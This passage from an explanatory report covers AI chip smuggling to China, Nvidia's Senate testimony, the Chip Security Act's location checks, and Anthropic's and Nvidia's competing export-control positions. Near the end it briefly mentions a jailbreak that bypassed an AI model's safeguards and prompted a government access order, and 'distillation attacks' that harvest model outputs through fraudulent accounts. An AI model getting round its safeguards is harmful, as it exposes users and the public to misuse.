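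This claim was already too strong, since the brokers' large deals and the Singapore charges were public by then. That July, the Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors had sold about $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips in three months. PC Gamer reported that the racks for sale were the size of a large suitcase and cost about $489,000 each. A smuggler therefore did not need to move a two-ton system.

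Nvidia maintained its position through 2025. In mid-November, it told Bloomberg that its checks on Megaspeed had found everything where it should be. By May 2026, after the Super Micro indictment, its emphasis had changed. A spokesperson told Gerut that Nvidia's own vigilance had led to prosecutions of "would-be smugglers" and that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because the company would not service diverted systems. Later that spring, Huang publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance, Techstrong IT (2026) reported.

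Huang finally acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and could not follow its chips through such a long supply chain. The diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", he said (The Korea Times (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after getting the impression that the company did not want it to look in all the boxes. He had still seen no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, he said, but Nvidia was investigating the company and its affiliates.

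The Super Micro case gives this defence some support. If people inside a server maker were helping the smugglers and had built replicas to deceive auditors, Nvidia would have struggled to find out. The defence is weaker for Nvidia's public statements. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. "It was not a lie," he answered, because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But in May 2025 he had denied any diversion by anyone. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he also testified that he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed.

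Nvidia's statement of November 2025 is even harder to reconcile with his testimony, because Nvidia vouched for Megaspeed's inventory five months after cutting the company off for obstructing inspections. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly gave a White House official a different reason for the break. According to a person familiar with the call, Teter blamed bad publicity about a Megaspeed executive.

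US officials suspect that executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang had a relationship with her that he did not report to Nvidia's board or the government. He told the senators that he had never given her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. The relationship raises the question of whether Nvidia treated a large customer too leniently. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked whether the relationship had raised any red flags, and Huang said it had not. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, said she could not tell whether she was hearing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Some senators called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board and of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has accused Lutnick's department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed.

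### What an exporter must know, and the Chip Security Act

When a customer abroad sends a controlled chip on, the original seller's liability under US law depends mainly on what it knew, so "willful blindness" is close to the legal test. A company that itself ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it did so by mistake.

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS also publishes lists of "red flags", such as a buyer who is evasive about whether goods are for re-export, and expects a seller to resolve them before shipping. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

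Huang told the committee he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. His denial is narrower than the legal test, because a seller can know that diversion is likely without believing it is happening. The hearing did not establish the key fact, which is what Nvidia's staff knew about Megaspeed while they were still selling to it. Nvidia faces no charges in either case.

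The Chip Security Act would shift attention from what the seller knows to where the chip is. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the bill would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to detect diversion, and chipmakers would have to report possible diversion. The Commerce Department would also study further methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts checks including on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

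In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A warehouse full of replicas might pass an audit, but the replicas could not respond to the signal if the checking software identified each chip securely. A genuine chip still in its box could not respond either, so an inspector would have to open the box.

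*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 because the Commerce Department could choose audits over location checks, and the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler with notice could move equipment before inspectors came. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, objects that the features the bill calls for are "complex, costly, and unproven" and could undermine foreign trust in American chips. Nvidia's own work weakens the claim that they are unproven. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that tracking technology Nvidia announced in December 2025 could meet some of the requirements, and Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling. MIT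 Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible (Newsroom America).

In early December 2026 the act was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, gave the last approval needed on the day of Huang's testimony, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had not yet published the final text. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so exported chips might not have to meet it until late 2027.

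## What the AI developer and the chipmaker each stood to gain

Most of what Anthropic requested in 2025 would have reduced Nvidia's sales but cost Anthropic very little, because Anthropic sells no chips and does not offer its models in China. Money could therefore easily explain both positions. The companies' accounts show roughly how much was at stake, at least for Nvidia.

### Nvidia's sales in China and Tier 2

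Nvidia has counted its Chinese sales in two ways. By billing address, China (including Hong Kong) accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13% of revenue, in the fiscal year to January 2025, according to Voronoi (2025), a data visualisation site. Nvidia later switched to counting by where customers are headquartered, which includes Chinese companies billed elsewhere. On that basis, Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) puts the same year's figure at $25.0 billion, or 19%.

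The H20 licence requirement cut into these sales at once. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April, all from before the requirement. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in the next one:

$2.5 billion + $8 billion = $10.5 billion in lost sales by late July 2025

The $4.5 billion charge covered unsold stock and purchase commitments. In its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia complained that the government had allowed no grace period to sell this stock, which had no market outside China.

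Nvidia could bear the loss, as it made a net profit of $18.8 billion in the quarter it took the charge. Its revenue for the fiscal year grew by 65% to $215.9 billion, while China's share fell to 9%. In February 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data centre computing chips to China.

Nvidia publishes no figure for Tier 2. Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China, including those in allies such as Japan and Germany, brought in $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, about 3% of revenue. But this figure is a poor guide to where the chips went, because Nvidia counts a sale as American if an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Revenue by billing address can instead overstate sales to Tier 2 customers. Singapore, a Tier 2 country, accounted for $9.0 billion in the quarter to April 2025, but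 more than 99% of the controlled data centre computing revenue billed there came from orders by US-based customers.

Nvidia told investors in its February 2025 annual report that the Diffusion Rule would shrink its market by limiting sales to Tier 2 countries, and to companies from those countries wherever they bought. It also warned that the rule favoured a few approved data centre operators, which might prefer "their own accelerators". Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the obvious candidates for approval, all design AI chips. By the end of May, after the rule's withdrawal, Nvidia had announced large projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in Tier 2.

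### Anthropic's rivals, chip supply and investors

Anthropic's potential gain is harder to estimate in dollars than Nvidia's, because it would come from weaker rivals and a better supply of chips rather than from sales. Anthropic was also far smaller than Nvidia, with annualized revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025, by its own account.

DeepSeek directly threatened Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older "for a good deal less cost" (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). A competitor with fewer chips would find it harder to train its next model and serve it to customers.

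Anthropic also needed chips. In its April comment, it wrote that supply was limiting American labs' compute, and argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build AI infrastructure both in the United States and overseas in the near term. If so, caps on Tier 2 countries would leave more for American buyers. The H20 ban would help them less, because American labs did not want that chip. Still, Nvidia reused some of the H20 materials, and the manufacturing capacity freed by the ban could go to other chips.

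By the spring of 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google more than $3 billion. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's (Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs). The benefit to approved operators that Nvidia warned about would therefore have gone to Anthropic's own backers. This benefit was limited because BIS allowed an approved operator to place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

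Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it. Nvidia's spokesperson implied this in May 2025 by referring to manipulating regulators. In Paris that June, Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that. In October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was mainly complaining about state laws on AI models, which critics say burden smaller American developers. Chip controls burden Chinese developers and Nvidia, so they are a poor example of the same strategy.

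### Amodei's stated reasons

Amodei published his essay in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He wrote that export controls were "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies still had to build better models. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. American companies would certainly have that many, he wrote, but China would not if the United States enforced its controls well. If China did get the chips, it could put more talent and money into military uses of AI and might take a commanding lead. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they could perhaps use it to build better systems and stay ahead.

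These reasons fit what Anthropic said elsewhere. It gave the same dates in its submissions to the government. Amodei had already called for democracies to keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, so DeepSeek's success in January 2025 cannot have been his original motive. But Anthropic could still have been acting out of self-interest, since a company that raises money to build powerful AI benefits when people believe it is near.

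Anthropic's willingness to lose money is better evidence. In September 2025, it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated, and later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. That is much less than Nvidia's $10.5 billion, but it was a large sum for a company of Anthropic's size at the time. In early 2026, Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk" (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

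Amodei's view of smuggling in January was closer to Nvidia's than Anthropic's was in April. He wrote that $1 billion of trade could be hidden but $10 billion would be hard to hide, and that a million chips might be "physically difficult to smuggle". He may have been too confident. Epoch AI's central estimates for 2024 and 2025 total about 450,000 smuggled chips, which would have cost about $14 billion at the price per chip in the Super Micro case.

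### Nvidia's public-interest argument

Nvidia argues that chip controls strengthen the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. It says Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will write their software for Huawei's chips, and their orders will pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. Once Huawei can make enough chips, Nvidia expects it to export them, and the United States will no longer be the supplier other countries rely on to build their AI. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia makes much the same argument to investors as to politicians, and its annual report said that controls had already led foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors.

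People without Nvidia's stake have made parts of this argument. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. It also argued that overly broad controls cost American companies sales and did little for American leadership.

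Amodei answered the argument about DeepSeek by citing reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American lab had. On his account, DeepSeek's engineers were not much shorter of computing power than their American rivals, so scarcity did not explain their inventiveness. This weakens the Brookings argument, but it is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim three months later that the controls had already slowed Chinese labs. Amodei expected the gap to open with the next generation of data centres.

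The claim about Huawei depends on what limits the company's output. In July 2025, Anthropic wrote that Huawei was struggling to make enough chips, and that American exports would not divert the Chinese government from its pursuit of self-reliance. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out of China may raise Huawei's profits but will not raise its production in the short run. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls.

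China's conduct also counts against Nvidia. When Washington agreed in the summer of 2025 to let the H20 back into China, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in a quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Because China is turning down American chips to build its own industry, offering them for sale will not alone keep it dependent on them.

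None of this disproves Nvidia's longer-term claim. A programme that began before the controls may still have grown faster because of them, and a forecast for 2027 is weak evidence about 2035. Nvidia's warning matters more the later powerful AI arrives.

### Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI

Chipmakers largely sided with Nvidia on the Diffusion Rule, but not all AI developers sided with Anthropic. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that the trade groups for chip companies and for makers of chipmaking tools both complained to President Biden about the rule.

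Microsoft develops AI models, buys Nvidia chips in huge numbers and was the largest investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In February 2025, its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the caps on Tier 2 countries but keep the security standards for data centres. Oracle, which rents out computing power, had attacked the whole rule in January, when its executive Ken Glueck called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.

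OpenAI's position was between Anthropic's and Nvidia's. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed keeping three tiers but moving most countries into the first, provided they committed to using AI in line with democratic principles. Tier 2 would have been reserved for countries that had failed to stop the diversion of chips to China. OpenAI thus wanted to keep China out as firmly as Anthropic did, but without caps on most of the world. In May it joined Nvidia, Oracle and others in the project in the United Arab Emirates.

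A company's plans abroad predict its position better than whether it makes models or chips. Microsoft and Oracle wanted to fill foreign data centres, and OpenAI was about to announce one. Anthropic rented its computing power and had less to lose from export caps. This explanation still relies on self-interest, but it allows for a company that supports controls on China and opposes the Diffusion Rule.

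### The GAIN AI Act

In the autumn of 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Self-interest alone would have led large American buyers to support the act and Nvidia to oppose it, and they did. Anthropic and Microsoft backed it, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business did so privately. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the act would solve "a problem that does not exist". Anthropic, however, had told the government in April that American labs were short of chips. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December.

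Microsoft had opposed caps on Tier 2 countries, where it wanted to build, but it supported restrictions on sales to China that would improve its own supply. This suggests that commercial interest shaped its position. Anthropic's motive is harder to infer, because its interest and its stated beliefs both favored the restrictions.

### Nvidia's investment and the H200

On 18 November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing power that runs on Nvidia systems. The deal made commercial sense for Nvidia despite the quarrel, because Nvidia gained a stake in a fast-growing developer and some of the money would come back as chip sales. It also gave Anthropic a reason to stop criticising Nvidia, which was now an investor as well as a supplier.

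In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. BIS published the terms in January 2026. A week later in Davos, Amodei told Bloomberg that the policy was a big mistake and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Amodei objected to the chip sales to China, which he would not have done if Nvidia's money had determined Anthropic's position. That does not show he acted on principle alone, because he also had an interest in holding back Chinese rivals. But it does count against the chip shortage as his main motive, since he objected even though BIS had required exporters to certify that American supply was sufficient and had limited Chinese sales to half the volume sold to American customers.

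### Anthropic's proposals of May 2026

In its paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic asked the government to do three things:

- Close the remaining routes to computing power, by acting against smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines.
- Punish and deter "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own on them.
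- Promote exports of American AI hardware and models.

Anthropic's self-interest alone would lead one to expect all three proposals. The distillation proposal would directly protect its product, and the third would help it find customers. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, arguing that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. It wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from an estimated several months at the time.

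The paper was friendlier to Nvidia than the 2025 comment. Anthropic named Nvidia first among the companies whose innovation had created the American lead. It no longer asked for the caps on Tier 2 countries, and it argued that installing American infrastructure abroad would deny China footholds. Huang had made a similar argument to Congress a year earlier. Nvidia's investment might explain the change, but so might the policy of the Trump administration, which had scrapped the caps and was promoting exports. Anthropic did, however, ask for tighter controls on China, where Nvidia had the most to gain from looser ones.

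It also had better evidence of smuggling. It cited the Super Micro indictment instead of chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters. But it counted all $2.5 billion of the front company's purchases as diverted to China, which is more than prosecutors have alleged.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including US residents and the company's own staff, from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning about this risk came from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon (Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). If so, one of Anthropic's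 main investors prompted the most damaging action the government had taken against its products.

A company guided only by self-interest would oppose controls on its own product after supporting them on someone else's. Anthropic did oppose this order, though it complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the jailbreak was narrow, had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

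Nvidia had made very similar complaints about controls on technology already "widely available", a licensing process without "clear standards", and a requirement on the H20 that took effect without notice. Anthropic had shown little sympathy for such objections to chip controls.

In the same statement, however, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In April 2025, it had also asked for export restrictions on some model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Supporting those restrictions while opposing the directive is consistent, because a company can cut off a customer's access at any time but cannot recall a stolen file. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order, and wrote that Anthropic's models were good at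 finding software flaws but "not uniquely good". A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate.

The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models for testing before release. Bove pointed out that the company, by then valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.
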